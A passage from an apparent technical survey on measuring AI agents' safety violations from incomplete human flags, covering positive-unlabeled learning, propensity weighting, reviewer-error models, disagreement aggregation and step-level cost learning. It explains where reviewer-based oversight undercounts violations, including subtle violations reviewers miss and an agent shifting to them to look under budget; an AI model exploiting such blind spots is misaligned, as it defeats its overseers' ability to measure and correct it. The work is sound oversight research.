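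The value of $p$ must be the share of violations in the mixture. In this formula, the mixture is all 10,000 episodes, including the flagged ones, so $p$ is 5%. If developers use only the 9,800 unflagged episodes, $p$ is 300 out of 9,800, or 3.1%. Bekker and Davis warn that papers and software differ on which setting they assume.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed that a very flexible model can use the subtracted term to lower its estimated risk, as it can with backward correction. The difference $\mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-p\,\mathbb{E}_V[\ell_0]$ represents a loss on acceptable cases, so its true value can't be negative, but its estimate can. Suppose a network memorises the 200 flagged episodes, gives each a violation score of 0.9999 and gives everything else a score near zero. With log loss, $\ell_0$ is about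 9.2 on each flagged episode. These episodes add 0.18 to the average over all cases, but the correction subtracts 0.46. The estimated risk is therefore about −0.28, below the zero risk of a perfect classifier, even though the network misses all 300 unflagged violations.

Kiryo and colleagues put a floor under the difference:

$$\tilde R=p\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{F}[\ell_1]+\max\big\{0,\;\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{\text{all}}[\ell_0]-p\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}_{F}[\ell_0]\big\},$$

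where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_F$ is the average over flagged cases. Once the difference reaches zero, the network gains nothing by pushing it lower. In practice training runs on small batches, and when a batch gives a negative difference their algorithm takes a step that raises it again, which undoes some of the memorising. The floor makes the estimate slightly too high on average, though this bias shrinks exponentially as the data grow.

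In one test, they trained a network to tell even digits from odd ones, using 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. With the unbiased risk, the training loss fell below zero, and the loss on new digits was higher than that of an ordinary classifier trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The non-negative version had the lowest test loss of the three. With a plain linear model, the floor never took effect and the two PU versions were identical. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) builds another non-negative risk for imbalanced data in which some positives are hard to tell from the other class, a setting close to that of rare, subtle violations.

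Doing without confirmed acceptable cases may cost less than one would expect. Kiryo and colleagues cite a comparison of error bounds in which PU learning beats ordinary supervised learning when

$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{n_V}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{all}}}}<\frac{1-p}{\sqrt{n_A}},$$

where $n_V$, $n_{\text{all}}$ and $n_A$ are the numbers of confirmed violations, mixed cases and confirmed acceptable cases. With 200 confirmed violations and 10,000 episodes, the left side is 0.0135, so supervised learning would need about 4,900 confirmed acceptable episodes to catch up. When violations are rare, the mixture is already close to a clean sample of acceptable behaviour. But this compares upper bounds, which may be loose, and it takes for granted both SCAR and the correct value of $p$.

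### Why flags don't reveal the prevalence

Dividing by $r$ and computing the PU risk both require a number that can't be determined from the flags alone. The rate of confirmed flags is $q=r\,p$, where $r$ is recall and $p$ is prevalence. If $q$ is 2%, prevalence could be 5% with a recall of 40%, 2% with perfect recall, or 10% with a recall of 20%. Looking at individual cases doesn't help, because halving $g(x)$ for every case and doubling $r$ leaves $r\,g(x)$ unchanged. The predicted flags are therefore the same, however many episodes the agent runs.

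The flags do limit how common violations can be. No violation probability can exceed 1, so $r$ must be at least as large as the highest flag probability of any case. In the example, that highest probability is 0.4, so the prevalence can be at most 0.02/0.4, or 5%. Mixture-proportion estimators produce an estimate by assuming that the prevalence equals this upper limit.

Bekker and Davis list four assumptions that justify this step. The strongest is that violations and acceptable cases never look alike. The second, which is weaker, is that some recognisable group of cases, called an anchor set, contains only violations. For example, if every episode in which the agent deletes a customer's database is a violation, the share of those episodes that reviewers flag equals $r$. The third is more general and allows any function of the features to pick out the group, instead of a few fixed attributes.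 The weakest, irreducibility, is that the distribution of acceptable cases is not a mixture that includes the distribution of violations. It would fail if some share of acceptable episodes looked just like a random draw of violations.

A simple estimator takes the classifier's highest output as $r$. *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay* (Peng and Billard, 2024) suggests it for a setting where the confirmed class is safe demonstrations. One overconfident score can spoil the estimate. If a single episode gets a flag probability of 0.8, the estimate of $r$ doubles, the estimated prevalence falls to 2.5%, and the agent appears to be under its 3% budget. More robust estimators pool many cases. TIcE uses a decision tree to search for a group with a high share of flags, and KM2 compares the whole distributions of labeled and unlabeled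 cases.

### Obvious and subtle violations

The correction can fail badly when reviewers notice some violations more easily than others. Suppose violations are split evenly between obvious and subtle, as in the previous section, but the gap between their flagging rates is wider, with reviewers flagging 75% of the 250 obvious ones and 5% of the 250 subtle ones. Reviewers then flag an average of 187.5 obvious and 12.5 subtle violations, so average recall is still 40%. Suppose also that the features clearly show which kind each episode is, even though reviewers often miss the subtle ones.

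| | True probability of a violation | Flag probability | Divided by 0.4 | Divided by 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious violation | 1 | 0.75 | 1.875 | 1 |
| Subtle violation | 1 | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.067 |
| Acceptable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An episode that is certainly a subtle violation gets an estimated probability of 0.05/0.4, or 0.125. An obvious violation gets 1.875, which is too high to be a probability. These errors cancel, so the uncapped estimates average to the true 5% over all episodes. But most implementations would cap each estimate at 1, which lowers the average to 2.8%, under the 3% budget.

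A mixture-proportion estimator would do slightly worse here. Obvious violations have the highest flag probability, so it would put $r$ at 0.75 and the prevalence at 2.7%. Even knowing the true average recall wouldn't protect developers if the agent switched to subtle violations, as the previous section showed.

The ranking is also wrong. An episode with a 10% chance of being an obvious violation, and otherwise acceptable, has a flag probability of 0.075, so it scores higher than an episode that is certain to be a subtle violation. Changing the threshold can't fix this. Bekker and Davis describe a milder case, the "probabilistic gap" assumption, in which reviewers flag a violation less often the more it resembles acceptable behaviour. The ranking is still correct in that case because the flag probability rises with the true probability of a violation, but it is wrong when a violation is clear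 from the features and hard for people to see.

Developers can measure a classifier's recall on the confirmed flags, but the result estimates recall on all violations only under SCAR. As with the Neyman-Pearson cap, a classifier that misses every subtle violation would still do well, with a measured recall of about 94%.

Some PU methods avoid the SCAR assumption by first looking for unflagged cases that are almost certainly acceptable, then training an ordinary classifier on those and the confirmed violations. In the "spy" method that Bekker and Davis describe, developers hide some confirmed violations among the unflagged cases, train a classifier, and treat as acceptable only the unflagged cases that score below every spy. These methods assume that unflagged violations resemble flagged ones. Only about 6% of the confirmed flags in the example are subtle, so ten spies have roughly an even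 chance of including no subtle violations. The method would then probably treat most subtle violations as acceptable.

### Weighting flags by propensity

If developers know how likely reviewers are to flag each kind of violation, they can correct for it. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, replace the constant $r$ with a propensity $r(x)$ that depends on the case's features, an assumption they call "selected at random", or SAR. A flagged violation with propensity $r(x)$ stands for $1/r(x)$ violations on average, and reviewers missed all but one of those. The estimated risk over $n$ cases is

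$$\hat R=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s_i\left(\frac{\ell_1}{r(x_i)}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{r(x_i)}\Big)\ell_0\right)+(1-s_i)\,\ell_0\right],$$

where the losses are those for case $i$. Every unflagged case counts as acceptable. Every flagged case counts $1/r(x)$ times as a violation and also carries a negative weight as an acceptable case, which cancels the penalties that training wrongly applies to the missed violations it stands for. For a violation, the expected contribution is

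$$r(x)\left(\frac{\ell_1}{r(x)}+\Big(1-\frac{1}{r(x)}\Big)\ell_0\right)+\big(1-r(x)\big)\ell_0=\ell_1,$$

which is the loss it should have. Acceptable cases never have confirmed flags, so they contribute $\ell_0$. When $r(x)$ is 0.4 everywhere, the weights are the same 2.5 and −1.5 as in the unbiased PU risk.

In the example, each flagged obvious violation now counts 1.33 times and each flagged subtle one 20 times. The 187.5 expected flags on obvious violations and the 12.5 on subtle ones are each scaled up to 250 violations, so the estimated prevalence is 5%. But half of that estimate comes from about a dozen flags. Because chance affects which violations reviewers notice, the estimate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 3.6% to 6.4%.

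Wrong propensities bias the result. If developers believe that reviewers flag 10% of subtle violations when they flag 5%, the estimated prevalence falls to 3.75%. If developers believe the rate is 2.5%, the estimate rises to 7.5%. Bekker and colleagues show that only the propensities of actual violations matter, and they expect underestimating them to bias the model more than overestimating them. For a safety budget, though, overestimating propensities is more dangerous because it hides violations. If reviewers never notice some kind of violation, no weighting scheme can recover it, because there are no flags to weight.

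Developers seldom know the propensities and can't estimate them from flags alone. If any case could have any propensity, a missing flag could always mean either a low propensity or a low probability of violation. Bekker and colleagues therefore assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features, such as log length and the tool the agent used. When those features take only a few values, developers can sort cases into groups within which SCAR holds and estimate recall separately for each group. Each group needs its own anchor set or similar assumption, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of features.

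To avoid splitting the data, they fit two models together, a classifier $\hat g$ and a propensity model $\hat r$. The algorithm alternates between two steps. It computes the probability that each unflagged case is a violation,

$$\frac{\hat g(x)\,\big(1-\hat r(x)\big)}{1-\hat g(x)\,\hat r(x)},$$

and then refits both models with these probabilities as weights. A case with a 50% chance of being a violation and a propensity of 0.4, for example, has a 37.5% chance once it has gone unflagged. When the classes overlap, they advise retraining the classifier afterwards with the weighted risk above.

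Bekker and colleagues tested this on eight ordinary datasets. They kept each positive label with a probability (its propensity) between 0.2 and 0.8 and hid the rest. The propensity depended on two or four added binary attributes, and the method was told which ones. It ranked cases significantly better than KM2, TIcE or training with unlabeled cases as negatives. Treating unlabeled cases as negatives sometimes beat the SCAR methods. Those methods aim to classify the right share of cases as positive, so if they pick the wrong cases, they add false positives to the false negatives. Positives made up 11% to 55% of each dataset, so the test doesn't cover violation rates as low as 5%. It also doesn't cover propensities as low as 0.05.

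SAR also requires that the data contain everything that influences flagging. This requirement fails if, for example, a customer's phone call draws a reviewer to an episode and nobody records the call. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) concludes that modelling is impossible in such cases unless the missing variables become available. An audit of randomly chosen episodes avoids this problem because the developers, rather than the reviewers, choose which episodes to check.

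### PU learning for reward models

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest recent test on language models. It learns a reward model, which scores a language model's responses, from user actions such as copying a response. Here the positive class is responses the user liked, the reverse of a flag, but a missing action is as ambiguous as a missing flag. A user who doesn't copy a response may dislike it, or may like it but have no use for a copy. The method, ImplicitRM, trains one network to predict whether the user liked the response and another to predict whether the user would act, then uses the formula above to divide the cases with no action between liked and disliked.

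The experiments used three datasets with explicit ratings and simulated which responses users would act on. The ratings in PKU-SafeRLHF measure how severe a response's harm is, and those in the other two datasets measure helpfulness and overall quality. The table gives $R^2$ against the true ratings on test data, where 1 is a perfect prediction.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
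|---|---|---|---|
| Silence counts as dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Unbiased PU risk | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Non-negative PU risk | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

The PU risks helped on every dataset, and modelling the propensity helped further. The benefit depends on how much feedback is missing. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM beat treating missing feedback as dislike by about 0.65 when users acted on 10% of the responses they liked, and by 0.10 when they acted on 90%.

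Wang and colleagues then used the safety reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and had another language model judge its answers to harmful requests. On HarmBench, a standard set of such requests, the trained model's safety score was 0.84 with the reward model that treated missing feedback as dislike and 0.93 with ImplicitRM.

These results come from simulated users. Wang and colleagues prove that the training loss is unbiased if the estimated probabilities for the silent cases are correct, but the proof doesn't show that the method will estimate them correctly. Both networks take the same features as input, and only the product of their outputs determines the predicted chance of a copy, so in principle they could swap roles and fit the data equally well. Bekker and colleagues avoid this by restricting which features the propensity can depend on.

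In *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use the non-negative PU risk to adapt a language model to one user's writing. That user's texts are the positive class, and other people's texts are the mixture. Because nobody can say what share of other people's texts "belong" to the user, they replace the prevalence with an estimated coefficient for how much the users' preferences overlap. They report better results than the methods they compared it with. Such a coefficient can be good enough for choosing between outputs, but a violation budget requires the real prevalence.

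The confirmed flags may also be less certain than PU learning assumes, particularly if a language model does the confirming. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) audit language models that act as judges. They warn that the decisions initially labeled "reliable" may come from the same judge that developers are trying to check. Treating that group as fixed can preserve and amplify the judge's bias, so their method keeps revising which of the judge's decisions it treats as reliable as people verify more of them.

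## When reviewers disagree about what is a violation

The corrections so far treat reviewers as one pool. If several people review each episode, their disagreements carry extra information. Reviewers may disagree because the rule settles the case and someone judged it wrongly, or because careful reviewers differ about what the rule forbids. Developers have to decide which explanation applies before they can turn the labels into a cost. They discard considered objections if they treat a dispute about the rule as error, but treating errors as disputes builds mistakes into the cost function.

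### Estimating the truth from unequal reviewers

The standard model of reviewer error comes from Dawid and Skene, who in 1979 wanted to estimate patients' true answers from the recorded ones, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019). In this model, each case has a true label that nobody sees, and each reviewer has a confusion matrix, which gives the probability that they assign each label to a case of each true class. With two labels, the matrix reduces to reviewer $j$'s recall $r_j$ and false-alarm rate $f_j$.

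If developers knew these rates and the prevalence $p$, Bayes' rule would give the probability $w_i$ that case $i$ is a violation. With $s_{ij}=1$ when reviewer $j$ flags case $i$,

$$\frac{w_i}{1-w_i}=\frac{p}{1-p}\prod_j\left(\frac{r_j}{f_j}\right)^{s_{ij}}\left(\frac{1-r_j}{1-f_j}\right)^{1-s_{ij}}.$$

And if they knew the probabilities $w_i$, they could estimate the rates by weighted counting:

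$$p=\frac1n\sum_i w_i,\qquad r_j=\frac{\sum_i w_i s_{ij}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad f_j=\frac{\sum_i (1-w_i)s_{ij}}{\sum_i (1-w_i)}.$$

They know neither, so they start from a rough guess, usually the majority vote, and alternate between the two steps until the estimates stop changing. This is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when annotators have different error patterns, which is when it beats majority vote.

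Suppose three reviewers check all 10,000 episodes in the running example. B and C have the familiar recall of 40% and false-alarm rate of 1%. A has the same false-alarm rate but catches 90% of violations. If their errors are independent, we would expect these counts for three of the possible combinations:

| Who flags the episode | Violations | Acceptable | Probability of a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
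| Only A | 162 | 93 | 64% |
| Only B | 12 | 93 | 11% |
| B and C, but not A | 8 | 1 | 89% |

Majority vote calls an episode acceptable if only A or only B flags it. The weighted answer is that an episode flagged only by A is a violation, because A rarely misses one and the other two reviewers often do. Majority vote finds 299 violations, or 2.99%, so the agent appears to be just within its 3% budget. Dawid-Skene starts from those majority labels and doesn't need to be given the reviewers' error rates. Its estimate of prevalence rises to 3.3% after one round and 3.7% after three, and eventually reaches the true 5%.

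Dawid-Skene assumes that, once the true label is fixed, one reviewer's error doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption fails when some violations are hard for everyone to see. Suppose each of the three reviewers flags 70% of the 250 blatant violations, 10% of the 250 subtle ones and 1% of acceptable episodes. Dawid-Skene then estimates a prevalence of 2.6%, a recall of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 1.2%. In effect, it finds blatant violations and counts most of the subtle ones as acceptable. With three reviewers, these estimates exactly reproduce the expected frequency of every combination of flags, so more episodes wouldn't reveal the mistake.

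An extension called GLAD gives each case its own difficulty. The chance that reviewer $j$ labels case $i$ correctly is $1/(1+e^{-\alpha_j\beta_i})$, where $\alpha_j$ is the reviewer's ability and $\beta_i$ is how easy the case is. GLAD helps if the better reviewers still label the hard cases correctly, but not if nearly everyone mislabels them. EM can also stop at a local optimum, as *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes, so the result can depend on the starting guess.

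### When the rule itself is in dispute

Dawid-Skene can't represent a reviewer who is right by a different standard. Suppose three of ten reviewers always flag jokes about a certain religion and the other seven never do. The model will probably treat the majority view as the truth and assign the three a high false-alarm rate, which also reduces the weight of their flags on everything else. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data annotation, makes a related criticism of standard agreement scores. A team can raise its score by removing dissenting annotators, and then mistake the resulting consensus for good data.

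In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) separate three causes of disagreement because each needs a different response. Annotators who misunderstand the task need better training. Ambiguous wording needs a clearer policy. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. When annotators hold different values, someone has to deliberate about how to accommodate them. They acknowledge that ambiguity and differences in values are often hard to separate, since clarifying a policy can mean picking a side.

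The method learns each annotator's rule from their labels. It marks which of 483 concepts (such as ammunition) appear in a text, then fits a simple model for each annotator that assumes the text is safe unless some concepts count against it. Developers can read and compare these models. When language models acted as annotators, the fitted models predicted their labels with over 80% accuracy. But a consistent pattern doesn't prove that an annotator holds a considered view. They may have misread the instructions and kept judging the user's question instead of the AI's answer.

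Small panels make it harder to tell why reviewers disagree. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of hate speech labels, acknowledges that with three annotators per post, a 2–1 split could reflect a real difference in standards or one person misreading the post. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, also uses three raters per response, but it narrows the question by choosing bilingual raters who have lived in the place concerned and asking them to judge by its laws and social context.

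### How much reviewers disagree

DICES is the most useful dataset here because so many people rated the same material. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of the detailed safety questions. They removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Of the remaining 36,400 ratings, just over 60% were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

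The crowd's majority label differed from a safety expert's on 34% of conversations. The expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe in 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4%. If the expert is right, majority vote misses many violations. But the experts write the rating guidelines, so the gap may partly reflect differences between company policy and public opinion. Aroyo and colleagues say that separating sincere disagreement from rater error needs more work.

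Reported agreement is higher in larger datasets, partly because of how the labels were collected. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports 81.68% agreement on whether a question-answer pair was safe, with an average of 3.34 labels per pair. About 55% of the pairs were unsafe, so two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree about half the time. Agreement was only 60.91% on which of two answers was less harmful.

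*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) reports 82% to 88% agreement between crowdworkers, quality controllers, managers, researchers and GPT-4. But annotators saw GPT-4's suggested label and analysis before deciding, and batches that failed GPT-4's inspection went back for relabeling. The figures therefore show that the process was consistent, but they are weaker evidence that people would have agreed without GPT-4's input.

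Some disagreement comes from asking reviewers two questions at once. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers who gave one overall preference between answers agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged safety and helpfulness separately, they agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness. This is another reason to keep the cost separate from the reward.

*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Most of the prompts were chosen to be borderline, and people disagreed most about those designed to be moderately to highly harmful. Features of the prompts explained 27% of the variation in ratings, while raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% once combinations of traits were included. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) did find average differences between groups in ratings of AI-generated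 images, with women giving a mean harm score of 1.08 out of 4 and men 0.85. But the *PluriHarms* result suggests that someone's group only weakly predicts what they will flag.

### Predicting each reviewer's judgment

If reviewers differ for good reasons, developers can predict each reviewer's label and combine the predictions later. Aroyo and colleagues describe a design by Davani and colleagues in which a shared network processes the text, but the model represents each rater separately. This design improved performance on subjective tasks such as detecting hate speech.

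In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) go further and let the developer choose whose judgments count. They used 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. When they reduced the ratings to toxic or not, annotators disagreed 35.9% of the time. Their network combines representations of the comment, the individual annotator and the groups that person belongs to, so it can use similar people's ratings when someone has rated only 20 comments. For a new comment, it predicts every annotator's rating. It then draws many juries that fit the developer's specification (six women and six men, for instance), combines the ratings within each jury, and returns the median jury's decision.

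Eighteen online moderators designed juries this way, and their choices changed 14% of classifications. The model's average error in predicting individual jurors' ratings was 0.62 points on the five-point scale, against 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. An explicit jury shows whose judgments are being used, but someone still has to choose its members.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard training on comparisons between outputs ranks them by Borda count when people differ in ways that aren't included in the model's input. Borda count is the average probability that people prefer an output to the alternatives, so it ignores how strongly they prefer it. Suppose seven reviewers rate the harm of output X at 0 and of output Y at 1 on a ten-point scale, while three others rate X at 10 and Y at 0. Seven in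 ten comparisons favour X as the safer output, even though its mean harm is 3 and Y's is 0.7.

Their alternative predicts a range of scores for each output. In one version, the model gives output $a$ a mean $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the predicted chance that someone prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed set of scores. The spread represents differences between people or standards, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow.

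Siththaranjan and colleagues mixed comparisons based on helpfulness with comparisons based on harmlessness and hid which was which. A standard model scored the harmful answer higher on 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. The version with fixed scores did so on 13.4% when they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the predicted range. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. The equivalent for a cost function would be to use a high percentile of predicted harm. The test shows that the method can detect two conflicting standards, but it didn't involve groups of people with conflicting values. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

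### Turning ten judgments into one cost

Suppose three of ten reviewers call an output a violation. If each reviewer, like B and C, catches 40% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable outputs, and their errors are independent, the output is a violation with 99% probability. This is because seven of ten such reviewers will often miss a violation, but three of ten will very rarely flag an acceptable output. A majority vote would wrongly set the cost to 0, when it should be close to 1.

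If all ten reviewers are careful and the dispute is real, no probability calculation settles the cost. Suppose all ten object to 250 of the 500 violations in the running example, three object to the other 250, and nobody objects to anything else. Whether the agent meets its 3% budget now depends on how developers combine the judgments:

| Rule | Cost if 3 of 10 object | Measured violation rate |
|---|---|---|
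| Majority vote | 0 | 2.5% |
| Mean | 0.3 | 3.25% |
| Protect a group that mostly objects | 1 | 5% |

Majority vote is simple, treats reviewers equally, and scores each output on its own, as a cost function normally must. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) proves that approval thresholds are the only rules that judge options independently while meeting a few basic fairness conditions. The threshold needn't be half. If an output needed 80% approval, three objections from ten reviewers would give it a cost of 1. The drawback of any threshold is that three objections count the same whether they come from people with mild, unrelated complaints or from a close-knit group for whom this output is among the worst possible.

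Averaging the labels preserves some of the minority's view. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that labels recording the spread of opinion can preserve valid disagreement and have improved predictions in several settings. But reducing the spread to its mean loses most of this benefit. Ten reviewers who all consider an output a minor breach, worth 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, produce the same mean as three who call it a full violation and seven who see nothing wrong. The Lagrangian subtracts $0.3\lambda$ from the reward in both cases, so the agent learns to accept either output for the same gain in reward. The standard deviation differs (0.46 for the contested output, zero for the minor breach), so developers who want to treat the two differently have to keep it, or the individual labels, alongside the mean.

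A rule that protects minorities addresses harm that a small group may bear alone, but the vetoes it grants could together block every output. If each of ten reviewers could block any fifth of the possible outputs, five reviewers whose objections don't overlap could block everything, including refusals to answer. Every output would then cost 1, and no policy could meet the budget. Dong and colleagues cite a 1981 result by Moulin that if something must always remain permitted, the share of options a group can block can't exceed its share of the voters.

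Their own rule stays within that limit. A group that makes up a share $g$ of the voters can block an option if all its members disapprove of it and all prefer the same alternatives to it, provided those alternatives make up more than $1-g$ of all the options. With ten possible outputs, three reviewers out of ten could block an output only if they all objected to it and agreed on at least eight better ones. A variant makes the group's power depend on how many voters approve of the option, as a compromise with majority rule. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) studies a family of voting rules with a similar purpose, in which raising one parameter gradually increases the protection of minorities.

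Vetoes also let one reviewer's mistake block an acceptable episode. If each of ten reviewers wrongly flags 1% of acceptable episodes, and their errors are independent, letting any one of them block an episode would block 9.6% of acceptable episodes. Requiring three objections would reduce that to about one in 9,000. The proportional rule, however, needs each reviewer's ranking of the alternatives as well as flags. Developers could predict those rankings with a model like the one in jury learning, but it would have the least data on the smallest groups, and predicting their objections incorrectly could remove the protection they were supposed to have.

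## Finding the harmful steps from one label per episode

Episode labels are enough to estimate how often an agent breaks the rule, but training it to stop takes more detail, because the Lagrangian subtracts cost from the reward at each step. Suppose every episode in the running example has 100 steps, and each of the 500 violations contains one harmful step, in which the agent submits a payment without checking the account number. The 295 flagged episodes then contain 29,500 steps, of which 200 are harmful. Developers could assign the whole cost to the last step and leave the learning algorithm to determine which earlier step was responsible, but this tends to be slow. The alternative is to infer a cost for each step from the episode labels, which is the credit-assignment problem.

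Finding the harmful steps resembles the standard problem of multiple-instance learning. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) defines this as learning from bags of instances, where a bag's label is positive if at least one instance in it is positive. Here the bag is an episode and the instances are its steps, although steps are ordered and depend on one another, unlike the instances in that definition. A correct "no violation" label clears all 100 steps, while a flag shows only that at least one of them was harmful. Comparing many episodes helps identify the harmful steps, since they should appear in flagged episodes and never in unflagged ones. Gelo and colleagues face the same problem with stop signals, which the next section covers.

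### Copying the label to every step

Let $v_t$ be a network's estimate of the probability that step $t$ is a violation. If a segment is acceptable only when every step is, the predicted probability that it contains no violation is

$$\Pi=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-v_t).$$

The natural way to train the network is to maximise the likelihood of the labels. An unflagged segment then has a loss of $-\log\Pi$ and a flagged one a loss of $-\log(1-\Pi)$. Chirra and colleagues start from this likelihood in their method, RLSF (Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback), but find that it breaks down on long segments. If the network gives each of 500 steps a 5% chance of being a violation, $\Pi$ is about 7 in a trillion. The network is already practically certain that the segment contains a violation, so a flag teaches it nothing about which step was responsible. The derivative of the flagged loss shows the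 problem:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v_t}\big[-\log(1-\Pi)\big]=-\frac{\Pi}{(1-\Pi)(1-v_t)}.$$

It vanishes as $\Pi$ approaches 0 and grows without limit as $\Pi$ approaches 1. When Chirra and colleagues tried a few training steps with this loss, the gradients quickly vanished or exploded.

They therefore replace $1-\Pi$, the probability that at least one step is a violation, with $\prod_t v_t$, the probability that every step is. The loss for a flagged segment becomes $-\sum_t\log v_t$. In effect, training copies the segment's label to each of its steps and fits an ordinary classifier. Since "at least one" is at least as likely as "every", the new loss is an upper bound on the original.

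The labels on flagged segments are now mostly wrong, but they are wrong in a useful way. If a given action in a given state appears $B$ times in flagged segments and $A$ times in unflagged ones, the best possible estimate is

$$v^*=\frac{B}{A+B}.$$

RLSF sets the cost to 1 if $v^*$ is above one half, and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels in the running example are all correct. The unchecked payment appears only in flagged episodes, so it has $v^*=1$ and a cost of 1. A step that is equally common in every episode has $v^*=0.05$ and a cost of 0. But suppose the agent tends to skip the invoice page before it makes an unchecked payment, and does so in 450 of the violating episodes and 300 of the acceptable ones. Skipping the page is harmless, but it has $v^*=0.6$ and therefore a cost of 1.

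With correct labels, the best estimate can err only by marking acceptable steps as unsafe. An unsafe step never appears in an unflagged segment, so its estimated cost is always 1. Chirra and colleagues show that the learned cost of a policy exceeds its true cost by the expected discounted number of acceptable steps for which $B>A$. This number can't be negative, so any policy that meets the budget on the learned cost also meets it on the true cost. The proof assumes that the labels cover every state and action and that the classifier reaches its optimum, which a neural network only approximates.

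The overestimate can be large when violations are common. If an untrained agent broke the rule in 80% of episodes, a harmless step that was equally common in every episode would have $v^*=0.8$, and the learned cost would forbid almost everything. Shorter segments reduce the problem, and it disappears when each label covers a single step.

### What missed flags do to the guarantee

The guarantee fails once reviewers miss violations. Chirra and colleagues don't work through this case, but we can apply their formula to the running example. At a recall of 40%, the unchecked payment appears in 200 flagged episodes and 300 unflagged ones. Its $v^*$ is therefore 0.4, and skipping the invoice page now has a $v^*$ of about 0.24. Both are below one half, so both steps get a learned cost of zero.

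The agent's measured cost is therefore zero, even though the agent breaks the rule in 5% of its episodes. The raw flags would have been less misleading, because they gave a rate of 2.95%. With a step size of 1, the penalty weight $\lambda$ now falls by 0.03 at each update, compared with 0.0005 under the raw flags.

Lowering the cutoff to $(r+f)/2$, or 0.205, restores the decisions that correct labels would give, for the same reason as with whole episodes. As before, it fails when recall varies. If reviewers flag 70% of blatant violations and 10% of subtle ones, subtle violations still get zero cost. The original cutoff of one half would assign a cost only to the 250 blatant violations, so the measured rate would be 2.5%, under the 3% budget.

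Developers also can't count on new data to correct the error. Chirra and colleagues argue that an underestimated cost tends to correct itself, because the policy visits the states where the cost is too low and receives feedback on them. But reviewers who miss 60% of those violations will give the same misleading feedback on the new data.

### RLSF with simulated labels

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks and three driving scenarios. In seven of the control tasks, the learner received one label per episode of 500 or 1,000 steps. In the other four, the robot had to avoid small obstacles and any contact was brief, so the researchers labeled every step, as they did in the driving scenarios. When they tried longer segments in one of the obstacle tasks, the overestimate grew and performance fell significantly.

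In the seven tasks with one label per episode, RLSF needed labels for between 650 and 4,200 episodes on average. It requests labels only for episodes with enough unfamiliar states. The two rival methods, which imitate good episodes and steer away from bad ones, received a label for every episode. In a task where a simple robot circles inside a boundary, RLSF broke the rule on 1.9% of steps, compared with 11.4% and 35.2% for the rivals. A standard constrained algorithm with access to the true cost broke it on 0.4% of steps in its best run. In seven of the 11 control tasks, RLSF earned at least about 80% of the reward from that algorithm's best run.

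Overestimated costs may explain some of the lost reward. In one task with a noticeable overestimate, Chirra and colleagues raised the budget to compensate, and reward improved. This is safe only if the increase is no larger than the overestimate, and developers can't calculate the overestimate in advance. If labelers miss violations, the learned cost may already be too low, and raising the budget would allow even more violations.

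These experiments use simulated labels, so they show only that copying each episode's label to its steps can locate the harmful steps when the labels are correct. They don't test what happens when reviewers miss violations.

### Tracking the chance that nothing has gone wrong yet

Low and colleagues take a different route in TraCeS. Their network reads an episode from the start and estimates, after each step, the probability $N_t$ that no violation has occurred so far. They assume that a violation can't be undone, so $N_t$ can only stay level or fall. Each step multiplies it by a factor between 0 and 1:

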